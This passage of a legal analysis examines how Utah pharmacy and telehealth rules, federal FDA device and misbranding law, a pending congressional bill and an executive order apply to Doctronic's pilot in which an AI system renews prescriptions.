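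## How pharmacy and telehealth rules apply

A pharmacist must fill a renewal before the patient gets the medication. The pharmacist, who normally has no connection with Doctronic, must decide whether the order counts as a prescription under Utah's Pharmacy Practice Act (chapter 58-17b of the Utah Code), and a wrong decision could put their license at risk. The decision is easy while a doctor approves each renewal first, but it gets much harder once the AI sends renewals on its own.

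### What makes a prescription valid

In the Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026), a prescription is an order that a "licensed practitioner" issues in the course of professional practice, or one issued under a collaborative agreement between pharmacists and practitioners. A practitioner is an "individual" whom the appropriate jurisdiction has licensed, registered or "otherwise authorized" to prescribe and administer drugs.

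A Phase One renewal fits these definitions. The AI prepares the order, but a licensed doctor approves it before it reaches the pharmacy, so the doctor has issued it.

For later phases, Doctronic would have only a weak argument that Utah has "otherwise authorized" the AI to prescribe, because software isn't an individual and can't administer a drug, and a prescription has to come from a licensed practitioner. A better argument is that the named prescriber issued the order using software. The act lets practitioners prescribe by computer, and the order carries the doctor's name and electronic signature, both of which section 58-17b-602 requires, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But a doctor who never saw the request will struggle to show that they issued the order.

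State rules add another obstacle. Under the Utah Administrative Code's *Operating Standards*, as of December 2024, an electronic prescription must go out "under the direct supervision" of the prescriber or the prescriber's designated agent. Doctronic might call its AI the agent. The rule lets an agent transmit a prescription if the transmission identifies them, which the AI label could do. However, sending a doctor's decision to a pharmacy is clerical, and in Phase Three the AI would also make the decision.

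In the Office's view, physicians approve these renewals through the protocol they set for the AI. Utah pharmacy law already allows similar collaborative agreements, in which a pharmacist carries out certain tasks under a protocol agreed with a practitioner, but both parties are licensed people. The State of Utah's slides for the Board list "collaborative practice" for AI as a possible long-term model, which suggests the Office doesn't regard it as settled law.

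Doctronic's best argument is clause A of the waiver, which permits its AI to authorize renewals "to a pharmacist licensed in the state". That permission would be pointless if the pharmacist couldn't fill them. But the agreement leaves in force every law that it doesn't expressly waive, and it never mentions the definition of a prescription. A Utah court would probably treat the renewals as valid while the agreement was in effect, because any other reading would defeat the agreement's purpose, but a cautious pharmacist would still want written confirmation.

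### What the pharmacist has to check

The Utah Administrative Code requires pharmacists to use professional judgment about whether an electronic prescription is accurate and authentic. If they have any question, they must make sure the order is valid before filling it.

Pharmacists also check whether the drug suits the patient. The Utah Code defines a drug regimen review to include checking the order and the patient's record for an unreasonable dose, duplicate treatment, harmful interactions, and signs that the patient is using too much or too little of a drug. A pharmacist who receives a 30-day renewal for ketorolac tablets should question it, no matter who authorized it, because the label limits treatment to five days. A dosing problem would be harder to catch for the apixaban patient who has just turned 80, because the pharmacy has her age on file but may not have her weight.

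The proposal attached to the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to label each AI renewal, give pharmacists a direct way to reach its Utah-licensed physicians, and train those physicians for the program. From Phase Two, Doctronic must also track how often pharmacists escalate renewals. A low rate could mean that the renewals are good or that pharmacists are too busy to call.

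The proposal doesn't require the label to show whether a doctor has reviewed the renewal. This mattered less when the whole pilot was going to change phases at once. Now that each group of drugs advances separately, a pharmacist could receive an eye drop renewal that a doctor has approved and a blood pressure renewal that no doctor has seen, with the same label on both.

The Utah Administrative Code requires a practitioner or the practitioner's agent to confirm an order by voice when the pharmacist requests it. But a prescriber named on the prescription may lose the protection of clause D by taking the call, so Doctronic has a reason to have someone who isn't named on it answer instead.

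Unlike the AI, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, as David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). Nau hopes pharmacists will get at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI that knows less about the patient.

Utah already lets pharmacists prescribe some drugs themselves. The Utah Administrative Code requires them to first assess the patient's current health, medical history, allergies and other medication, and to consider whether to refer the patient elsewhere. Doctronic's interview collects much of the same information, so the AI's main disadvantage is that it relies on the patient's own account for most of it.

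It's unclear how much work the pilot saves pharmacies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that some pharmacists found the pilot convenient when a patient needed a new authorization. Nau expects many patients to learn they have run out only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then call their usual doctor as before. Patients without internet access can't use the service.

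### What the pharmacist risks

Part 5 of Utah's pharmacy act makes it unlawful to dispense a prescription drug to someone who has no prescription from a practitioner, with a narrow exception for certain public health programs. A violation is a class A misdemeanor. The Division can also fine violators up to $10,000 for a single violation or $2,000 a day for a continuing one, whichever is greater.

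If a later-phase renewal turned out not to be a valid prescription, the pharmacist who filled it could therefore face legal trouble, and the waiver offers little protection. Clause B covers only the use of Doctronic's AI. Clause D covers only clinicians whom Doctronic employs or contracts with, not a pharmacist at a local drugstore. It also lists the conduct codes for physicians, nurses, physician assistants, psychologists and several other professions, but not the code for pharmacists, so even a pharmacist employed by Doctronic would have no protection from discipline under the pharmacy act.

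The drafters may have left pharmacists out because they thought a pharmacist who fills a renewal that clause A permits is doing the usual job and needs no mention. The Division would also look foolish if it punished pharmacists for filling renewals after signing an agreement to send them. Discipline or prosecution for an ordinary renewal seems very unlikely, although the Division's promises don't bind prosecutors.

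The risk would be greater if Doctronic broke the agreement or the agreement had ended. If it lapsed in October and a renewal that no doctor had reviewed reached a pharmacy in November, Clause A would no longer apply. The pharmacist could point to the doctor's name and signature. But the AI label protects patients by prompting pharmacists to look more closely, so a pharmacist who didn't would find it hard to claim that nothing seemed unusual.

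The pharmacy act also protects a pharmacist who warns a patient about a drug's dangers and then fills an unconventional prescription, but only if a health care provider acting within their scope of practice has departed from the medical norm. A pharmacist would have trouble using this protection for an AI's mistake, since nobody chose to depart from the norm.

Refusing to fill a prescription is also risky, though mostly for the patient. The act's list of unprofessional conduct doesn't include this, although the Division can add to the list by rule. But a patient who goes home without a blood thinner may have a stroke, and the family could argue that a careful pharmacist would have made a phone call instead of turning the patient away.

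A pharmacist who doubts a renewal may also be able to dispense an emergency refill of the old prescription. The Utah Code's *Emergency refills*, in the text current to January 2025, allows this without the prescriber's approval if the patient is currently taking the drug, it isn't a controlled substance, and the prescriber isn't promptly available. The pharmacist must judge that the refill is in the interest of the patient's health and dispense no more than the emergency requires.

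The usual limit is a three-day supply. If the prescription is on file at that pharmacy and has run out of refills, or expired within the past 30 days, the pharmacist can give up to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is less. The pharmacy can do this only once per prescription and must tell the prescriber as soon as practicable. If an AI renewal looks wrong on a Friday evening, this may be the safest way to cover the patient over the weekend, provided the old dose is still safe.

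### Renewals that leave Utah

Most state laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription. In a January 2026 discussion of pharmacies that operate in more than one state, Quarles asked whether an AI renewal would be valid, invalid or legally ambiguous in a state that hasn't recognized AI prescribing, and whether pharmacies could transfer the renewal across state lines. The firm also asked how records should show that an AI made the decision, and how a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" would apply.

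That last term comes mainly from controlled substance law, under which pharmacists and prescribers share responsibility for making sure a prescription is legitimate. The pilot excludes those drugs, but pharmacists still have to judge whether an ordinary prescription is valid, so the firm's question is still fair.

The pilot's limits keep most renewals inside Utah. Clause A covers only pharmacists licensed by the state, and Healthesystems reports that patients must confirm that they are in Utah and choose an in-state pharmacy. A renewal could still be transferred out of state. For example, a student in Provo might get a 90-day renewal of an antidepressant, collect the first 30 days' supply, move to Idaho, and ask a Boise pharmacy to fill the rest.

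Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pharmacist in Boise would have to apply Idaho's. If a Doctronic doctor approved the renewal in Phase One, it is much like any other prescription from a Utah doctor. If no doctor reviewed it, the pharmacist would have good reason to refuse the transfer unless Idaho law clearly allowed it. Doctronic could avoid the problem by having a doctor review the renewal before the transfer, or the student could see a clinician in Idaho.

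The Boise pharmacist might not realize there was anything to check. Utah allows electronic transfers between pharmacies that share a live database, and the system must record the transfer, the prescription number, the receiving pharmacy, and the date and time. The Utah Administrative Code doesn't require that record to mention AI. The Boise pharmacist may see only a doctor's name unless Doctronic's label stays attached to the prescription.

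Utah pharmacies must keep electronic prescriptions for at least five years, but they don't have to record whether an AI authorized them. Doctronic has promised to identify its renewals but hasn't specified a format, so the notice might appear in a free-text comment that a pharmacy's software can't search. An auditor trying to find every AI renewal in a chain of 50 stores would need a more consistent format.

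The label on the pill bottle must name the prescriber, here Doctronic's doctor, and may no longer name the cardiologist who chose the drug. A hospital nurse who calls the doctor on the label may reach someone who has never heard of the patient.

No pharmacy board appears to have answered Quarles publicly. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy (2026) listed Doctronic on its February 24 agenda and the "Office of AI" on its July 28 agenda, but neither agenda states a position. Board members have raised clinical concerns about particular drugs, including blood thinners and steroids. The Office responded in May with its proposed safeguards, which don't address whether an unreviewed renewal is a prescription.

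The Division could settle the question within Utah by adopting a rule with the pharmacy board's help or by using one of the joint interpretation agreements that the Legislature created in 2026. Two sentences confirming that pharmacists may fill these renewals and that the Division won't discipline them for doing so in good faith would remove most of the risk under state law. Other states would have to decide for themselves.

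### How section 16 changes the telehealth law

Doctronic treats patients online, so Utah's telehealth statute also matters. The Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) applies to a "provider", meaning an individual or other licensee that the state has authorized to deliver care. Software wouldn't normally qualify, but section 16 of the agreement requires the AI to follow the statute as if it were a telehealth provider, with some exceptions. If the AI doesn't, Doctronic loses the Division's promise in clause C not to enforce the telehealth rules.

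| Part of the statute | What a telehealth provider must do | What section 16 does for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) | Act within the scope of a license and meet the same standards as in traditional care | Keeps the duty |
| (2)(b) | Establish a relationship with a new patient, including by giving credentials | Accepts the proposal's patient workflow instead |
| (2)(c) | Take and document a clinical history, establish a diagnosis and look for reasons not to prescribe | Accepts the patient workflow instead |
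| (2)(d) | Be available for follow-up care | Keeps the duty |
| (2)(e) | Know what medical help is available near the patient and refer when necessary | Accepts the proposal's escalation protocols instead |
| (2)(f) | Keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Drops the duty |
| (2)(g) | Offer to report the treatment to the patient's regular provider | Keeps the duty |
| (4) | Not prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or a patient-generated history | Treats the AI as complying if it follows the patient workflow |
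| (5) | Hold an active license in good standing and follow licensing law | Drops the duty |

**Standards and licenses.** The agreement drops the rule that a provider must have an active license but keeps the duty to act within the scope of a license. The AI has no license, so it can't meet that duty. This looks like an oversight, and a court would probably read the duty together with clause A, which allows the renewals. The other half of (2)(a), which holds telehealth to the same standards of practice as traditional care, is more useful to patients. An injured patient could cite it as evidence that the state expected the AI to do as well as a doctor.

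**Clinical history.** A human telehealth doctor must establish a diagnosis and check for reasons not to prescribe. Under the agreement, the AI only has to follow the steps in Doctronic's proposal, from the identity check to the eight-part interview. If the AI skips the Surescripts search, which is one of those steps, the ordinary duty applies again. But if it follows every step and the steps leave out an important question, it has still complied under the agreement.

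The law blog Health Law Advisor traced Utah's limit on questionnaires to H.B. 152, which it expected to make prescribing without a live interaction unlawful. The statute's wording is narrower, because it forbids only prescribing based "solely" on one of three sources. Doctronic could reasonably argue that its AI also uses pharmacy records, which the patient didn't create. The photograph of the bottle adds little to that argument, because the statute counts medical data that a patient gathers as patient-generated history. Even if the AI replies instantly, the chat isn't a live interaction, because the statute's definition requires two-way audio and video.

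Section 16 makes that argument unnecessary in Utah while the waiver lasts. Without a waiver, a company offering the same service would have to rely on that argument.

**Referrals.** The statute calls for a provider to know about emergency services near the patient. Doctronic's escalation protocols send difficult cases to one of its physicians and don't mention local emergency care. The chatbot may well tell someone with chest pain to call 911, but the agreement doesn't make that a condition of complying with this part of the law.

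Other laws on access to medical records still apply. Oddly, though, dropping this one means that patients whose renewals the AI approves lack the statute's full protection, while patients sent to a Doctronic doctor for a telehealth visit still have it. This is because section 16 requires any clinician who deals directly with a Utah patient by telehealth to be licensed.

Nau worries that a patient's usual prescriber won't find out about a renewal without actively looking for it. Section 16 provides a safeguard that Doctronic's proposal never mentions. Because the agreement keeps subsection (2)(g), Doctronic must ask a patient who has a designated health care provider for that provider's contact details. It must then send the provider a record or report within two weeks, as far as privacy law allows, unless the patient objects.

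In the apixaban example, the cardiologist should therefore have received a report about a month before the patient's bleed, if the patient had named the cardiologist as her provider and hadn't refused. A cardiologist who read it might have noticed that the patient had turned 80. Regulators can also easily audit this duty by checking whether Doctronic sent the reports.

### Whether the AI should see the patient's chart

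Utah's telehealth law lets a provider take a clinical history from the patient "or another provider". It doesn't require human doctors to obtain the patient's existing chart. In its memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to set a stricter requirement for Doctronic: access to each patient's electronic health record.

The Office described what the AI misses without a full medical record. A Surescripts search shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record might show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she has become pregnant, or that a doctor diagnosed bipolar disorder after prescribing an antidepressant. It might also show that a specialist stopped the drug last month while the old prescription still looked active at the pharmacy.

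The memorandum compares the AI with the care patients already get. By 2021, about 96% of nonfederal general hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had used certified electronic records, but their systems often don't share information well. Emergency doctors regularly prescribe for patients they have never met. Telehealth companies renew long-term drugs without the patient's earlier records, and most states let pharmacists give emergency refills. According to the memorandum, only Arizona and Oklahoma limit those refills to declared emergencies.

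The pharmacist comparison is the most relevant because it involves someone continuing an existing drug with little more than a dispensing history. It shows that Utah already accepts some renewals based on limited information, but the emergency refill law is much stricter than the pilot. A pharmacist can refill the prescription only once, only when the prescriber isn't promptly available, and for no more than 30 days. Doctronic's AI can authorize a 90-day supply even when the patient's doctor is available, and can do so again later. The memorandum leaves out the one-refill limit and the pharmacist's duty to tell the prescriber.

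The Office recognized that the settings differ. The AI has none of the advantages of in-person care. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and take vital signs, and often prescribes only a short course. An urgent-care clinician can at least see how the patient looks and behaves, and a local pharmacist may know the patient.

The Office raises the strongest objection to its own conclusion in the same memorandum. Missing records are generally most dangerous for the patients the pilot is meant to serve. A gap in the chart matters less for someone who needs ten days of treatment for an infection than for someone who has taken a blood pressure drug for six years and whose kidneys are slowly getting worse. The Office conceded that its comparison with emergency care was "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model.

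It considered three policies:

- **Option A** would require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record through a recognized exchange network, or the patient to accept a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend those steps and record the reason if the patient declined, but the patient could still get the renewal.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

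The Office recommended Option B. It reasoned that the formulary already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, that many existing services work with similar information, and that the pilot would produce useful data, including on why patients don't share their records.

The first reason is the weakest, because the formulary includes drugs that need regular blood tests. The second is stronger, because if Utah lets a telehealth doctor renew lisinopril after talking to the patient, Doctronic can fairly ask why its AI needs the whole chart. But a doctor can notice things during a video visit that a text chat would miss, and has a license at stake. Doctronic would reply that a doctor makes the final decision in Phase One anyway. That doctor, however, sees the same limited information as the AI.

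The Office also worried that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, but that concern seems overstated. Someone with no records to retrieve could have taken the free appointment, and Doctronic would have started a record for them. Option A would mainly have excluded people who refused both record retrieval and the appointment, along with some who couldn't manage a video call. Those exclusions matter, but they probably affect far fewer people.

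Option B has a different weakness because patients decide whether the AI gets the information. A patient may refuse because the form is tedious, even though their chart shows that a doctor stopped the drug. Recording why patients refuse will help the Office understand the problem later, but not in time for that patient.

A requirement that varied by drug would make more sense than any of the three options. The Office's proposed safeguards for blood thinners come close to this because they call for laboratory results, the most important part of the chart for these drugs.

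## Whether federal law allows it

Utah could relax its own pharmacy and telehealth rules for Doctronic, but not the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main national law on drugs and medical devices. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, so if the act forbids the AI's renewals, Utah's permission doesn't make them legal. The agreement itself leaves Doctronic subject to federal law.

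Gerke, Parikh and Cohen identify two possible violations of federal law in their New England Journal of Medicine article. The software may be a medical device that needed the FDA's authorization, and an AI's renewal may not be a valid prescription. The problems are separate, so even if the FDA authorized the software, a pharmacist would still need a prescription from someone whom federal law recognizes as a prescriber.

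### Whether the software is a medical device

The federal act's broad definition of a device includes an instrument, machine or "similar or related article" that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, as long as it doesn't work mainly through chemical action in the body. Software can qualify, depending on its purpose. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such", according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A language model isn't a device when it drafts appointment reminders, but it might be one when it decides whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner.

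Doctronic's renewal service seems to fit the definition of a medical device, because it asks whether a drug is working, looks for dangerous interactions and authorizes more treatment. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen wrote that it "should probably be considered a device", according to an excerpt in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Neither the FDA nor a court is known to have ruled on the question.

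A device of this kind would typically need FDA authorization before launch, "even if it's in a pilot stage", Gerke says in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper*. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually gets authorization by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Federal rules also allow clinical studies of unauthorized devices, but an ethics board must review them, and the FDA must approve the riskier studies in advance. A state waiver doesn't replace either process.

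Doctronic argues that its AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) likewise argues that the FDA has left Doctronic alone largely because the agency doesn't regulate medical practice. The FDA does treat doctors this way, and the federal act even bars it from interfering when a practitioner chooses to use a "legally marketed device" on a patient. But that protection covers only devices that are already legal to sell. The FDA still reviews surgical robots, for example, even though states license the surgeons who use them.

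The argument is stronger when the software replaces the doctor. If deciding on a renewal is medicine, a federal agency that sets standards for the software comes close to setting standards for medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. But the statutory definition of a device depends on what a product is for and has no exception for products that do a professional's work.

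### The exemption for software that supports clinicians

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the act, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
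4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Doctronic's AI probably meets the first two, since a photograph of a pill bottle isn't a medical image. The other two require a clinician.

In Phase One, a doctor reviews the AI's recommendations. Doctronic has a reasonable case for the exemption if it shows that doctor the patient's answers, the pharmacy record and the guideline the AI applied, but not if the doctor sees little more than a recommendation to renew.

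The exemption fits Phase Two badly, because the doctor looks at the renewal only afterwards. It fits Phase Three even worse, because there would usually be no professional to weigh the AI's advice.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026, the day Utah announced the pilot. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) reports that the agency expanded its interpretation of the third condition. The broader interpretation may help companies whose software advises doctors, but the FDA can't use guidance to remove the statute's reference to a health care professional.

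A separate exemption covers administrative support for health care facilities, such as billing and scheduling. Renewals probably fall outside it, even though the Office describes them as administrative work, because deciding whether someone should keep taking a drug such as prednisone has little in common with those tasks.

### Whether an AI's renewal is a prescription

The second possible violation concerns 21 U.S.C. 353(b), which Congress added to the act in 1951. It covers drugs that are unsafe without a practitioner's supervision, so it doesn't apply to over-the-counter products such as the melatonin on Doctronic's formulary. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only in one of three ways:

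- "upon a written prescription of a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug";
- on an oral prescription from such a practitioner, which the pharmacist must promptly write down and file;
- by refilling either kind of prescription "if such refilling is authorized by the prescriber", in the original prescription or by a later oral order.

Dispensing the drug without the required prescription makes it "misbranded while held for sale", even if the bottle contains the right pills and has an accurate label.

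Gerke reads "practitioner licensed by law" as a licensed human and cites the third clause, on refills. A Doctronic renewal fits the first clause better, because the original prescriber's authorization has run out and a different doctor's name goes on the new prescription. The choice of clause makes little difference, since both require a practitioner.

Misbranding is a crime even if nobody meant to break the law. A first offense can bring up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. The pharmacist dispenses the drug and so faces this federal risk in addition to those under Utah's pharmacy act. The federal act also prohibits causing a violation, so a prosecutor could charge Doctronic too.

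The legal scholars Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson also wrote about the pilot in "The first AI drug prescriber" (JAMA, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, cites them on misbranding. According to the article, selling a drug without a licensed practitioner's prescription would have been a crime "without this waiver". That wording implies that Utah's waiver resolves the federal problem, which is true only if a state waiver can satisfy a federal requirement. The article does acknowledge that Congress or the courts may have to decide whether "practitioner" can include an AI.

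### The best replies

Doctronic's simplest reply is that the practitioner is the doctor named on the prescription. This is a strong defense for Phase One, because a licensed doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The News Bureau's summary of the New England Journal article describes the AI as working without oversight after the first 250 renewals, but omits Phase Two. In July, doctors were still approving every request in advance. The misbranding argument therefore applies mostly to the later phases the pilot was designed to reach.

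In Phase Three, Doctronic would have to argue that a doctor prescribes by setting the protocol that the AI follows. Standing orders for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, provide some precedent. Before naloxone became available over the counter in 2023, many states let pharmacists dispense it on one doctor's authorization to people the doctor would never meet, and federal health officials encouraged this. But a licensed pharmacist carried out each order, and naloxone, unlike apixaban, does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

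Another reply is that Utah's waiver counts as licensing by law, because "licensed by law" simply means permitted by state law. Congress left it to the states to decide who may prescribe, which is why the powers of nurse practitioners and pharmacists differ from state to state. Utah has allowed the AI to authorize renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce described it in its announcement as able to "legally participate" in the decision.

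The text of the federal act makes this difficult. In the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, Congress defined practitioners to include those "licensed, registered, or otherwise permitted" to handle the drugs. The 1951 provision uses only the word "licensed". It also requires a license to "administer" the drug, which a chatbot can't do because administering a drug means giving it to a patient.

Utah's agreement also weakens this argument, because a promise not to punish someone for lacking a license is hard to describe as a license. The reply based on the named prescriber is stronger, but it also becomes doubtful once that doctor stops reviewing requests.

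### What the FDA has said and done

In January 2026 the FDA declined to comment on the pilot. By July, the Associated Press was reporting that the agency had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. An FDA spokesperson was less definite in the same story, saying that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The spokesperson's statement is not a ruling that Doctronic's software is legal or a promise to leave it alone.

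The FDA came closer to the subject on August 18, when its device center released a discussion paper on generative AI. The paper ranks AI functions by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale runs from general information to "fully autonomous" action (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to Innolitics, one of the FDA's examples is an AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision. The FDA ranks this as less risky than an AI that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

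That example is a problem for Doctronic's position, since the FDA's device staff evidently think a device might prescribe. But it doesn't settle the question, because the FDA stresses that *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* isn't guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also avoided saying which functions are devices.

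Some of the ideas in the paper would suit a renewal service. The FDA is considering tests modeled on how doctors qualify, much as Bressman proposed. One would check whether the software can handle doses that depend on a patient's weight and kidney function, which the apixaban example got wrong. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including reviews of sample cases by independent clinicians. Phase Three includes a similar review, but the agreement doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of Doctronic.

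The comment period ended on October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on November 3 that the agency had received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. Binding rules are probably a long way off. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, and notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but did not issue key guidance until years later.

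In September, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, cites an apparent exception. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that follows up with patients between visits. By Innolitics' account, a language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol governs what it does, and a clinician supervises. The FDA may not count the product as a generative AI device.

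UpDoc's design suggests that Doctronic could let a language model conduct the interview and have fixed, testable rules decide each renewal. This might not require a complete redesign, because Doctronic's proposal already describes clinical guidelines and preset thresholds. Getting clearance without a supervising clinician would be much harder.

The FDA has a pilot called TEMPO, similar to Utah's sandbox, that exempts selected digital health companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Doctronic isn't known to be in the program, but joining a program like it would give the company federal permission that Utah can't provide.

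### What non-enforcement does and doesn't protect against

As long as the FDA takes no action, Doctronic can operate without a federal warning letter or a court order to stop. "It all comes down to the FDA," Gerke told the News Bureau. That is mostly true in practice, because only the federal government can enforce the act. Neither a patient nor the Board can sue Doctronic under it.

The protection could disappear quickly, because the FDA has promised nothing and can change its mind at any time. Utah's Division, by contrast, signed an agreement with conditions and an end date. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a renewal from January 2026 could remain open to prosecution until January 2031, two years into the next presidential term. Doctronic would answer that it operated openly and the FDA didn't intervene. A judge or jury might sympathize, but the statute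 still applies when the FDA doesn't enforce it. Prosecution is very unlikely over ordinary renewals that doctors approved, but it would be more likely if an unreviewed renewal killed someone.

Even if the FDA announced that "practitioner" includes an AI with a state waiver, a court could disagree. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

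Like the Division's promise, the FDA's restraint doesn't stop an injured patient from suing under Utah law. The patient might cite the missing authorization as evidence that Doctronic was careless, though a court could decide that it proves little about a particular renewal. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review can avoid many state claims about safety. Doctronic can't use that defense because its software hasn't been through that review.

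Whatever the FDA does, pharmacy chains and insurers can make their own decisions about federal law. A chain could refuse the AI's renewals, and an insurer could refuse to pay for them. Many developers are also cautious. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants.

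An expert quoted by Law360 saw the opposite risk, that companies might avoid meaningful compliance with federal law "if the FDA turns a blind eye". Both effects are plausible, and a company that waits for clear rules may lose customers to one that proceeds without them.

### The Healthy Technology Act

Congress could settle the prescription question by changing the definition of "practitioner." H.R. 238, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would amend 21 U.S.C. 353(b) so that the term could include AI. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, a state statute must authorize the AI to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it.

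Doctronic's pilot would probably fail both the FDA and state authorization requirements. The company has no known FDA authorization, and the FDA said in July that it hadn't authorized any AI chatbots. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* explains that the state statute would have to authorize the AI to prescribe the particular drug. Utah's statute lets agencies waive rules, but the list of drugs is in a contract. Doctronic could argue that the contract gets its authority from the statute, but a cautious legislature would pass a clearer law.

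Critics can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if AI already qualified as a practitioner under current law. Supporters can point to its official title, which describes the change as a way to "clarify" the law. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed, so neither point should count for much.

In late August 2026, Modern Action still listed H.R. 238's latest action as referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, but Schweikert or another member could reintroduce it.

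### The executive order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, a few weeks before Utah announced the pilot, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a uniform and less burdensome national policy on AI. According to Sheppard Mullin, the order directs the Justice Department and other agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The government could then challenge those laws in court or use federal funding as leverage.

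The order mainly targets state restrictions on AI, while Utah's waiver removes restrictions. Sheppard Mullin thinks the pilot may fit the administration's policy, but warns that the pilot's reporting duties and other conditions could draw scrutiny if federal standards change. That risk seems small, because Doctronic accepted those conditions voluntarily in return for the waiver. A state that banned AI prescribing outright would be a more likely target, though the order does not change states' authority over medical practice.

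The order can't resolve Doctronic's problem under federal law, because a president can tell agencies what to prioritize, but only Congress can change what counts as a device or who counts as a practitioner. The order appears to remain in force, and no federal challenge under it to Utah's pilot is publicly known.
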